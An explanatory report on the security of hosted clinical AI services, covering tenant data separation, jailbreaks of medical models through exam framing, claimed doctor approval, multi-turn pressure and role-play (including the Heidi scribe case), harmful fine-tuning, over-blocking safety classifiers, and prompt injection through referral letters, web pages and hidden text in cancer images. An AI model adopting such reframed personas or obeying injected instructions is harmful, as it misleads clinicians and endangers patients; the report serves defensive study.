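# Guardrail bypass, training-data extraction and cross-customer leaks in hosted clinical AI services

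## What a hosted clinical AI service contains and what its rules forbid

A hosted clinical AI service is a language-model product for health care that a vendor runs on its own or rented servers for many customers. A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to text. Each customer, which may be a clinic, a hospital or a whole health system, is called a tenant, and its users and data share the service's machines with those of other tenants. In the United States, much of the data these machines handle is protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health data covered by the federal law HIPAA. HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA) with any vendor that handles PHI for it.

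Vendors' usage terms, the clauses and policies on what customers and users may do, typically forbid bypassing the safety measures, extracting the data the vendor used to train the model, and probing other customers. These rules concern different parts of the service, and someone can break one without breaking the other two.

### The services in use

PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* describes how documentation scribes work: a microphone in the exam room records doctor and patient, the software drafts a note from the audio, and the doctor reviews the draft before it enters the medical record. Abridge, a scribe vendor, supports more than 100 million conversations a year by the same account, and Cleveland Clinic used a rival product from Ambience Healthcare in more than 3.5 million encounters in its first year. Scribes now do more than take notes. The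 US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Abridge at more than 75 medical centers, where its functions include pre-visit notes and order recommendations, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Abridge extended an assistant with access to patients' charts across its customer base of more than 300 tenants.

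Question-answering tools for clinicians are closer to a search engine for the medical literature. The most widely used in the United States is OpenEvidence. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The underlying study covered 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. These tools began outside the hospital's systems and held only what a clinician chose to type, but that is changing too. In March 2026 Mount Sinai, a New York health system, announced that it would put OpenEvidence directly into its electronic health record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

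A hospital workspace is a general assistant for the whole organisation. OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January and listed HCA Healthcare and Boston Children's Hospital among its early customers. Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude for Healthcare, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* names Banner Health as an early adopter. At AdventHealth, a system of more than 50 hospitals, the rollout covers finance, IT and human resources as well as clinical departments, so many account holders have no patients.

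Patients use patient-facing assistants directly, without going through a hospital. ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature, lets people connect their own health information to ChatGPT, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches suite of AI tools for hospitals, health systems*. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* does not list it among the products for which OpenAI offers a BAA.

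Some vendors also build on other vendors' services. Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI, which automates tasks such as appointment scheduling, all use OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software calls OpenAI's models. A hospital that buys from one of these companies shares that company's system with its other customers, and the company in turn shares OpenAI's system with OpenAI's other customers.

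### One request, followed through

The example below is invented, including the names. A vendor called Corvane sells an assistant that reads charts and answers clinicians' questions. Corvane runs its own model on rented servers. Two hospitals, Eastgate and Fenwick, subscribe to the service. Dr Lind, a kidney specialist at Eastgate, asks what has changed in Mr Hale's results since his last visit.

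She signs in through Eastgate's staff login, which confirms her identity to Corvane. Corvane's software labels her request with her tenant and role. Every later separation between Eastgate and Fenwick depends on that label being correct.

Next the software puts the system prompt in front of her question. The system prompt is the vendor's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, what it must decline and how to cite. Corvane uses the same two pages for every customer and adds a paragraph of local policy for Eastgate.

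The software then retrieves Mr Hale's laboratory results, medication list and recent notes, including a scanned letter from an outside clinic. These records join the context, which is everything the model reads for one answer: the system prompt, conversation, retrieved records and tool results. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), for example, announced a link to Epic, a widely used health-record system. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, each user signs in with a personal Epic account, access is read-only, and the existing chart permissions apply. The record system should therefore reject any request from the model for a chart that Dr Lind is not permitted to open.

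An input filter now screens the text for signs of an attack. The filter is a guardrail, which is any measure meant to keep the model within permitted behaviour. The system prompt and the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests are also guardrails. If Corvane screens only what Dr Lind typed, nobody checks the outside clinic's letter. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend screening medical notes, imported documents and web content as well as the user's own words.

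The model then drafts an answer, and its processors may be working on a request from Fenwick at the same time. An output filter checks the draft for harmful content and for personal data that should not be there. Corvane's assistant can only read. For services that can also act, Goh and colleagues would add a check that each action is within the model's permitted scope, and would have a clinician approve any significant action, such as changing the record.

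Each request leaves two traces, in the KV cache and the log. A model works through text in order, and the intermediate results for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. When two requests open with the same text, the results for that opening are identical, so the server can store them in the KV cache and reuse them. Every Corvane request opens with the same two pages, so Fenwick's doctors get faster answers because Eastgate's doctors asked first. The time saved can also reveal that a cache is in use. The log records who asked and when, which filters reacted and, depending on the retention setting, the text itself. People other than Corvane's staff may also be able to read it. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, a customer's own administrators may be able to see content and usage logs.

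| Step | Whose data is present | What Eastgate and Fenwick share |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Dr Lind's identity, role and question | The account system |
| System prompt | Corvane's instructions, Eastgate's local policy | The common two pages, word for word |
| Retrieval | Mr Hale's chart, the outside clinic's letter | The retrieval software, but not the record systems behind it |
| Input filter | The text under screening, up to the whole context | The filter and its rules |
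| Model | The whole context, plus any training text in the weights | The weights and the processors |
| Output filter | The draft answer, with Mr Hale's results | The filter and its rules |
| Cache | Intermediate results from the whole context | The memory, and the entries for the common two pages |
| Log | Identity and time, perhaps question and answer | The logging system |

Eastgate can inspect the top rows of this table far better than the bottom ones, because its own security team runs the staff login but cannot see Corvane's memory. Goh and colleagues' checklist is likewise written from the hospital's side. It makes hospital IT responsible for authentication and rate limits, developers for screening and filtering, and clinicians for approving consequential actions, but it has no item for keeping customers separate from one another. They present it as a conceptual framework that still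 needs validation in real health systems.

### Three places where patient data can be

People often speak of "the data in the AI" as if it were one thing. In Corvane's service it is three.

The weights are the numbers that training produced. Corvane fixed them before either hospital signed up, and both hospitals use the same ones. The weights can hold passages of training text that the model is able to reproduce, which is called memorisation. They can hold text about Mr Hale only if Corvane trained on it. OpenAI states that it does not train on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Exame reports a similar assurance from OpenEvidence about clinical data in its institutional version. Both assurances come from the vendors themselves and cover only what customers put in, not patient data a vendor may have acquired elsewhere.

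The context belongs to one conversation. Mr Hale's chart is in it because the software just put it there. An attack on the context gets the model to repeat or act on text it contains, and what the attacker can reach depends on what retrieval fetched and which tools the model can use.

Fenwick's data sit in caches, logs, search indexes and databases on the same machines. Ordinary software uses tenant labels, access checks and memory management to keep the data away from Eastgate. Whether that software works has almost nothing to do with how readily the model refuses bad requests.

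Suppose Dr Lind's answer contains the name and diagnosis of a woman she has never heard of. The model may have memorised these details from a training document, someone may have misfiled the woman's letter in Mr Hale's chart, or Corvane may have leaked the details of one of Fenwick's patients. The woman may also not exist, since language models invent plausible people. The answer looks the same in all four cases, so Corvane has to check the retrieval log for a misfiled letter, the training data for a memorised record, and Fenwick's patient list for a leak. A remedy for one cause doesn't fix the others. Removing patient records from the next model's training data wouldn't repair a faulty cache, and giving each hospital its own cache wouldn't remove the misfiled letter from Mr Hale's chart.

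Some features carry data from one store to another, and a buyer should look for them. OpenAI's "improved memory" brings a user's past chats into later ones. It is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, the BAA does not cover it, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter PHI when using it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples, moves text into the model's weights. OpenAI permits fine-tuning on PHI through its API once a customer has a BAA and the required retention arrangement. A hospital that does this gets a model whose weights may hold patient data, and the general promise about training is not relevant to that model.

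### What the three prohibitions cover

The ban on bypassing safety measures covers jailbreaks, in which a user's input gets the model to do something its guardrails are meant to prevent. It also covers prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as the outside clinic's letter, so that the model follows them instead of those from its operator or user. Goh and colleagues also use the term, as "direct" prompt injection, when the user types the overriding instruction, and lawyers use it for attempts to obtain a system prompt. System prompt leaks fit best under this ban too, because the system prompt is part of the context and the attacker has to defeat a guardrail to see it.

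The ban on extracting training data covers two attacks. In training-data extraction, the attacker queries the model until it reproduces memorised text. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out only whether a given record was in the training data, but in medicine that can be enough to disclose a diagnosis, as when the data set consists of HIV patients. Model extraction is a different attack that copies the behaviour of a vendor's model by training a new model on its answers, and it need not expose any patient's record. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence accused a company called Veracity-Health of doing this with more than 600 tailored questions.

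The ban on probing other customers covers attempts to read another tenant's stored records or infer its activity from shared caches and response times. It does not cover accidental leaks. If a bug in Corvane's software shows Fenwick's chart to Dr Lind while she is doing her job, a patient's privacy is breached even though no user has broken a rule.

### Who attacks, and who has agreed to anything

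The curious clinician has a valid account and can open every chart that the hospital's permissions allow. The hospital has signed the vendor's contract, and the clinician must follow the hospital's policies and usually the vendor's terms. Those policies may not be clear. In a survey of 3,151 physicians by Doximity, a US company that sells software to doctors, nearly half described their institution's AI rules as still evolving, according to PYMNTS.

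A competitor can get the same kind of account wherever a service admits individual clinicians. In February 2025, OpenEvidence alleged that a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, had posed as a medical provider in Florida to gain access (Bloomberg Government, *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets*, 2025). OpenEvidence later sued Doximity, and by Steptoe's account the defendants in that case admitted causing queries about the system prompt to be sent to OpenEvidence's platform. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claims against them but kept its claims for breach of contract. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported the settlement in October. The attacker best documented in public is therefore a business that has an account, is more interested in the product than in patients, and can be held to the usage terms.

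A malicious patient may have an account on a patient-facing assistant and have accepted its consumer terms. With a scribe, the patient has no account, but their speech still provides much of the model's input. Some states now require that patients be told about the recording, though being told does not make them a party to the vendor's contract. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure, and Rhode Island requires notice and a review of the note.

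An attacker who poisons a document needs even less access. They only have to get a letter, a referral or a web page to a place where the model will read it, and they may never learn which hospital or vendor it reached. They have no login to suspend and have signed no agreement.

A thief who logs in to a tenant account with a real user's stolen credentials can access whatever that user can, including patient charts. The hospital is bound by the vendor's terms even though the thief never agreed to them, and the vendor's log records the breach under the name of the doctor whose password was stolen.

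Last, a network observer sits between Eastgate and Corvane, on a hospital's wireless network or at an internet provider. Encryption hides the content of the messages but not their size or timing, and no contract binds the observer. Tenants can also measure timing, but a Fenwick employee who measures how quickly Corvane answers does so through an ordinary account, under terms that Fenwick has signed.

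## Jailbreaking by users of clinical models

A jailbreak needs only the ability to type into the service, which a curious clinician, a competitor, a malicious patient and a thief with a stolen password all have. Prompt injection instead reaches the model through a letter or a web page, and requires different defences.

### Why refusals give way

Conventional software enforces a rule by checking it. If Dr Lind is not listed in Eastgate's record system as someone who may open a chart, the system withholds it however she words the request. A model's refusal is a learned tendency, not the result of such a check. During training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests, which makes it more likely to decline similar ones. The knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights, so changing the wording enough can make an answer more likely than a refusal.

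*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) cites an analysis by Wei and colleagues that traces jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. "Competing objectives" means that developers train a model both to help and to refuse, so a request that makes helping seem right can outweigh the tendency to refuse. "Mismatched generalisation" means that a model learns medicine from a wide variety of text but learns refusal from a much narrower set of examples. It may therefore be able to answer a request phrased in a way it never learned to refuse.

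A system prompt has the same weakness. Corvane may write in it that the assistant must never recommend a dose, but the model receives that instruction as text in the same context as Dr Lind's question. Vendors train their models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's words, but this is also only a tendency.

### Why medical questions are hard to guard

Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make a bomb, so a vendor can refuse all such requests without turning away many legitimate users. A request for the highest safe dose of a strong painkiller for a patient with failing kidneys is harder to handle, because people with different purposes could type the same sentence. A pharmacist may need the figure before dispensing, a patient might use it to take more tablets without calling anyone, and a person planning an overdose might treat it as a starting point. Refusing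 the request would withhold information the pharmacist needs, but answering it may harm the others.

Corvane has evidence of Dr Lind's role because she came in through the staff login, which attached a role to her request that she can't change by typing. A typed claim to be a pharmacist is just text that the model can't verify. A patient-facing assistant has no staff login, so it lacks this evidence. Even a verified role shows only who is asking, not why.

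*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test set of 1,100 harmful requests that sound medically plausible. The requests fall into ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus, and about 40% use professional or forensic language. The best commercial model, GPT-5.3, gave unsafe content in reply to 0.2% of the requests, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3. Most of Grok-4.3's failures came from one category, questions about chemical and biological weapons phrased in medical terms, where 75.5% of its replies were unsafe.

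### Reframing and claimed authority

Many jailbreaks leave the question as it is and change the apparent reason for asking. Buskila tested this on MedGemma-4B, a small medical model whose weights Google publishes. Google's documentation rules out five behaviours: giving a specific dose, making a definite diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, saying whether two drugs are safe together, and advising someone to skip emergency care. Buskila generated 50 questions for each behaviour from templates, worded each question six ways and ran every version three times, for 4,500 answers. One version was the plain question, as a control. The other five repeated the question, ordered the model to disregard what it knew, insisted on an answer, presented the question as an exam item, or claimed that a doctor had already approved the unsafe course.

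The plain questions drew a forbidden answer 29.0% of the time. The exam framing raised that to 53.1%, the claimed doctor's approval to 43.7% and repetition to 37.3%. The order to disregard prior knowledge reached 32.7% and plain insistence 32.1%, but the paired tests could not distinguish these two increases from chance. A filter that looks for commands to ignore instructions would catch attempts that barely raise the rate and miss the two that work best, because those read like ordinary questions.

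The topic affected the percentage of forbidden answers more than the attack did. The table gives this percentage for the plain question and for the two strongest framings.

| Forbidden behaviour | Plain question | Exam item | Claimed doctor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a drug interaction | 87.3 | 91.3 | 50.7 |
| Definite diagnosis | 32.9 | 84.0 | 59.3 |
| Specific dose | 17.3 | 71.3 | 36.0 |
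| Prescribing a treatment | 5.3 | 18.0 | 47.3 |
| Advising against emergency care | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.3 |

The model had almost no guardrail on drug interactions to bypass. The exam framing worked when the answer was a fact that a student might have to recall, but it did not get the model to break the rule about emergency care. Only the claim that a doctor had approved did that. In one reply, the model told a patient to follow the supposed doctor's advice and stay at home after a seizure of more than five minutes. Claiming a doctor's approval made the model break the drug interaction rule less often, probably because asking whether it agrees prompts it to disagree.

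These percentages measure how often responses broke Google's rules, and some breaches are far more harmful than others. A firm warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, counts as a breach although it is sound advice, and so does a warfarin dose that the model made up for a six-month-old.

Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Buskila used three automatic judges: a language model, a set of text patterns, and a model that decides whether one text implies another. All three agreed on only 36.1% of the answers, and the exam framing's success rate was 53.1%, 33.3% or 9.9% depending on the judge. Buskila argues that the ranking of the attacks holds even though the absolute rate does not. The published figures support this only for the exam framing, which ranked first or second under every judge. The claimed doctor's approval ranked second under the language model,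 last under the text patterns and first under the third judge. The study tested one small model, in English, on one Apple computer, without the filters a hosted service might add.

### Pressure over many turns

A person who meets a refusal can try again. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extended 466 patient-style prompts from an existing benchmark, on subjects such as unsafe home remedies and vaccine myths, into conversations with four user messages each. In the strongest version, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversation so far and wrote each new message, choosing among tactics such as urgency, claimed expertise and emotional appeals. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

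With a live attacker, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 34.8% of the opening prompts and 77.7% of the second messages, after which the rate hardly changed. The rate at the fourth message was only 58.6% when the follow-ups were fixed in advance, and 59.7% when the attacker could reword them but not change the order of tactics. Sheoran and Hao attribute the difference to the live attacker's freedom to choose its tactic. That explanation fits poorly with their own count. The live attacker merely restated the request in 51.1% of its second messages, and doing so was often enough to get an unsafe reply from this model.

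Unsafe replies increased most for health misinformation, from 15.0% to 83.8%, and least for diagnosis, where the model had already replied unsafely to 69.7% of the opening questions. The rule on diagnosis, like MedGemma's rule on drug interactions, was weak even without an attack.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same rate, 31.8%, but fell to 4.1% by the fourth message against the same attacker. It openly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. A hospital that compared the two models on single questions would have found no meaningful difference between them.

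Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe replies more often when a stronger model wrote the attack messages. When a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, 49.4% of replies to the second message were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The later turns of the run with the second copy are unusable because the attacking model refused to write the fourth message in 53.9% of conversations, and the software passed those refusals on as though a user had typed them.

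The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o-mini served as both attacker and judge in the main runs, and as judge it was given only the latest exchange. Neither tested model had a system prompt. A finished product might resist better, but how much better depends on how well its system prompt withstands the same attacks.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Refusal is stored in the model's weights, so further training can unintentionally weaken it. Li and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with medical models from the same family. The general model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the MedHarm queries. One medical model, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and 47.5% of its replies were concrete enough to act on. Another medical model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so the effect depends on how developers train the model. A buyer can't infer it from the word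 "medical" on the product.

Someone can also deliberately fine-tune a model to give harmful advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on patient notes paired with harmful answers. The model then recommended vaccination in 20.4% of cases, down from 88.1%, and a dangerous drug combination in 60.2%, up from 1.0%. Malicious instructions in the prompt had similar effects without any training. The study measured changes in advice, not loss of refusals. On three standard sets of medical questions, the poisoned models scored at most 6.5 points below models fine-tuned on clean data, and some scored higher. A hospital that accepts a model based on its exam results would probably miss the tampering.

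An ordinary user of a finished product can't fine-tune it, but the vendor can, and so can a tenant whose contract allows it, as OpenAI's contract does for some API customers. Whoever fine-tunes the model should rerun the refusal tests afterwards, because results for the original model no longer apply.

### The same request in another language or format

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that refusal, if learned from a narrow set of examples, weakens in languages with little training text. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of jailbreak, a role-play persona and automatically refined prompts, on 13 models in 15 languages grouped by how much training text exists. Gemini-2.5-Pro resisted 68.8% of attempts in the high-resource group, which includes English, Arabic and Chinese. It resisted 55.4% in the middle group of Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali,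 and 56.8% in the low-resource group of Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

Only DeepSeek-R1 refused less at each step down in language resources, and its second drop was less than a tenth of a point. Five of the 13 models refused more often in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The refusal rate of the small Qwen-2-1.5B rose from 45.2% to 70.4%, possibly only because it could not write a usable answer in Somali. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a garbled reply may well pass as safe. The group averages also combine English with seven other languages, so they don't show how far any one language differs from English. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. For a hospital, the practical lesson is to test in the languages its own patients and staff use, because the size of a language is a poor guide to the result.

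File format can matter too. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) asked three commercial systems to alter doctors' excuse notes, which let a student miss an exam or an employee stay at home. They prepared ten public templates, none with real patient data, as images, PDFs and plain text. Their requests simply named a detail to replace, such as the patient's name, the date or the diagnosis, and gave the new value. Each system received 2,100 requests.

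Gemini 2.5 refused none of the requests and GPT-image-1.5 refused 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 66.0% overall, including 100% for images, 91.1% for PDFs and 7.0% for plain text. Claude models ordinarily return text and do not edit pictures, and the study counted any reply that declined the task as a refusal, so some of the image refusals may reflect a missing ability. That explanation does not apply to the 7.0% for plain text. All the systems responded in much the same way whether the request mentioned a doctor's note or just "a document".

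Most of these requests needed no jailbreak because no guardrail blocked them. How many of them a vendor should stop is debatable. A clinic secretary filling in a template makes the same request as a forger, and, as with the pharmacist's question about a dose, the request doesn't show the model which of them sent it.

Yadav and Yadav also tested whether the forgeries would fool people. They recruited 123 online raters, asked them to imagine checking students' notes, and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. Each rater saw three original notes and three altered ones, all as images. The raters flagged 125 of the 348 altered notes. They flagged slightly more of the 348 originals, about 152 if calculated from the published precision. An employer who wants to be sure about a note therefore has to call the clinic. The test used only the best forgeries, in which the edit was correct and nothing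 else had changed, whereas about a third of GPT-image-1.5's images had some unintended change elsewhere.

### Role-play and the Heidi scribe

In role-play, the user gets the model to answer as a character to whom its rules do not apply. A detailed public example involves Heidi, a clinical documentation scribe made in Australia. IT Brief New Zealand's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026) reported in March that every emergency department in New Zealand had access to an AI scribe. The Otago Daily Times identifies the scribe as Heidi and reports that 1,250 doctors and front-line staff were using it. Health NZ, the public health service, had endorsed the enterprise version after privacy and security reviews, according to its *Generative AI and large language models*.

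The system prompt for Heidi, an AI scribe, barred the model from suggesting a diagnosis or treatment. *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes how the company's testers used only typed messages to get the model to set those instructions aside and take on an unrestricted persona. They then gave it an invented patient with tiredness, nausea and several risk factors for heart disease. The model had declined to diagnose her before the jailbreak, but afterwards it gave a diagnosis. It also produced guidance on identity theft, poisoning and drug making.

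Mindgard considers the diagnosis the more realistic danger. A busy doctor already has the scribe open, with the patient's details in it. The hospital has approved the tool, so the doctor may trust its opinion more than a general chatbot's.

Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, replied that nothing could happen to users. According to the Otago Daily Times, he argued that a user would have to deliberately take a series of steps in their own session and then choose to act on the result. He called this a known property of language models and denied that it was a vulnerability in Heidi's product. He also said that Heidi had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard made contact, and called Mindgard's post an overclaim. Sonny Taite, Health NZ's director of digital innovation and AI, called it a minor issue in an isolated test session. He said that it put no patient information at risk,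 affected no users, did not connect to Health NZ's systems, and showed the safeguards working as they should.

The two sides are largely talking about different safeguards. Mindgard does not claim to have seen a real patient's record or entered anyone else's session, so its account does not contradict what Heidi and Health NZ say about patient data. But the rule against diagnosis, which kept the product a note-taker, did fail. Welsh is right that general chatbots have the same weakness, but Health NZ did not intend to give its emergency doctors a general chatbot. His company's position is also less settled than he suggests, since the Heidi Health (2026) disclosure policy lists prompt injection and model manipulation among the vulnerabilities researchers may report. Australia's medicines regulator is reportedly reviewing the product.

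Mindgard has also tested Doctronic, an AI system that manages prescriptions. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*, citing The Register, reports that the testers found it relatively easy to make Doctronic reveal its system prompts and accept changes to them. Welsh's argument that nothing happens unless the user acts on the answer would be weaker for a product that handles prescriptions. Both demonstrations come from a company that sells such tests, and they show that an attack can succeed but not how often.

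### Classifiers before and after the model

A jailbroken model can ignore the instructions in its system prompt, so vendors also put separate checks around the model. One such check is a classifier, a program that labels text, for example as harmless or as a request for help with self-harm. It is often a smaller language model. The surrounding software uses the label to decide whether to pass the text, block it or add a warning. Corvane's input and output filters could both be classifiers.

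A persona that the clinical model has adopted does not automatically carry over to the classifier, although the classifier is also a trained model and can make mistakes. An output classifier is particularly useful against reframing because a dose in milligrams looks much the same in the answer even if the question is presented as an exam item, though the classifier still cannot determine whether the reader will be a pharmacist.

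Li and colleagues ran four classifiers on the harmful MedHarm queries and on 1,000 legitimate questions from a medical exam collection. The table uses their counts because their published percentages for Granite-Guardian and ShieldGemma are slightly higher than those calculated from the counts.

| Input classifier | Harmful queries blocked, of 1,100 | Legitimate questions blocked, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
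| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-3B | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI-omni-moderation | 506 | 2 |

At these rates, Llama Guard would block 740 of every 10,000 legitimate questions. OpenAI's classifier would block 20, but it would let through more than half of the harmful queries. The wrongly blocked questions included some on relieving breathlessness in dying patients and on safe sedation in intensive care. Wrongful blocking would therefore probably most affect specialists who work with dangerous drugs every day, and they are the people most likely to find a way around a tool that keeps blocking their questions.

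Blocking can also remove help that the model would have given, such as a referral to a doctor for someone who asks about a lethal dose. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the harmful queries, and Llama Guard cut this to 0.1%. But the researchers also scored how far each reply offered something safe and useful, such as general safety advice or a referral, and that score fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 with Llama Guard.

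Sheoran and Hao tried warning the model instead of blocking the user. When their classifier flagged a message, the software added a note before it stating the type of risk and how the model should behave. Against the live attacker, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's replies that were unsafe at the fourth message fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, though at the second message 46.1% were still unsafe. By the fourth message the classifier identified the right type of risk only 48.5% of the time but mistook only 1.5% of the harmful messages for harmless ones, so warnings evidently helped even when they gave the wrong type of risk.

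The classifiers also had a high rate of false alarms. One built on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, and one built on Claude Sonnet flagged 16. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a general collection of safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Few clinical questions look like that, so the data do not quite support Sheoran and Hao's conclusion that nearly half of safe patient questions would set off the GPT-4.1-mini classifier. A false alarm in their design is also less disruptive than a block, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a more guarded one. Li and colleagues' figures of 0.2% to 7.4% are a better guide to clinical use, though they come from exam questions, which are tidier than what a doctor types between patients. In either design, a flag may also raise an alert that someone has to read.

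Neither figure shows how Li and colleagues' four classifiers would handle the requests that MedGemma answered too freely. MedHarm's queries concern poisonings, overdoses and assaults. A classifier that recognises those may well let through a polite exam question about an infant's dose of warfarin, because the question resembles ordinary medicine even though it breaks Google's rules for the model. To catch such questions, a vendor would have to build a classifier based on its own product's rules, as Sheoran and Hao did with their five medical categories, and measure its false alarms on questions from its own clinicians. A service with a staff login could also set a stricter threshold for patients than for pharmacists, though none of these studies tested this.

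## Prompt injection through records, documents and web pages

Dr Lind's question about Mr Hale is legitimate, but whoever wrote the outside clinic's letter could have included a sentence meant for the model. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak, and the attacker doesn't need an account.

### Instructions and data in the same text

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. When a hospital database looks up a patient whose surname is also a command word, a well-written program passes the name in a slot reserved for values, and the database never runs it. A language model has no such slot. Corvane's system prompt, Dr Lind's question, Mr Hale's potassium results and the clinic's letter reach it as one continuous run of text. Corvane can mark where the letter starts and stops, even with markers that no outsider can type, but the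 markers only influence the model and can't prevent it from acting on the words between them. Training a model to give such text less authority makes it less likely to follow instructions there but, as with refusals, doesn't guarantee that it won't. Programmers also can't check prose against a fixed format, a point *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) makes in comparing prompt injection with attacks on databases.

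Medical records make the problem worse because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as "stop ibuprofen" and "repeat potassium in two weeks". The model would be of little use to Dr Lind if it ignored every order in a chart, but if it takes them into account, a forged order can mislead it.

An attacker can change a model's answer without giving it a command, for example by adding a false note that a specialist panel advises against a drug. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, count such persuasive text as prompt injection, along with hidden commands, provided that an attacker put it there to change the output. This wider definition matters for defence because a detector that looks for commands will miss a forged consultation note that contains none.

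An injection is direct if it is in the user's message and indirect if it is in something else the model reads, such as the letter. Direct injections don't always come from the user, since malicious software on a doctor's computer can add text to her message after she presses "send".

### Ways into a clinical service

Referral letters are the simplest route for prompt injection. Outside clinics write them, patients bring them in, and staff scan and file them without checking for hidden text. A filed letter stays in the chart, where the AI may retrieve it whenever a clinician asks a question. Clinicians also copy passages from old notes into new ones, so a planted sentence can end up in a note that an Eastgate doctor has signed.

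Images can carry text too, in tiny letters or in a shade that barely differs from the background. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals routinely accept scans from outside radiology practices, on discs or through servers with varying protection.

Many assistants also search a library of guidelines or the open web. An attacker who gets a fake guideline update into the library reaches every hospital that uses that library. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which instructions on a web page got an assistant to reveal its earlier conversations with users.

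A browser extension can read and change Dr Lind's message before her browser encrypts it, so a secure connection to Corvane doesn't protect the message. The extension may also be able to change the answer on her screen, which no improvement to the model would prevent.

Connected tools are another route for prompt injection, because whatever a tool returns is added to the model's context. If the assistant reads a clinic's appointment requests, anyone who can fill in the comment box on the booking form can add text to that context.

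### Hidden text in medical images

Clusmann and colleagues took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and asked four models to describe each one. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. In the attacks, they added an instruction to report the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared as typed text, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it.

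| Model | Cancers missed without injection (%) | Cancers missed with injection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The attack success rates in the article, from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o, roughly match the increase from one column to the next. The article gives a total of 594 attacks, but the counts behind these four rates add up to 509.

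Faint or tiny text was about as harmful as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast partly protected the Claude models, perhaps because they could not read the words. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers when the text was low-contrast, compared with 69% when it was clearly visible.

The researchers then tried telling the models to answer ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation. Neither measure helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

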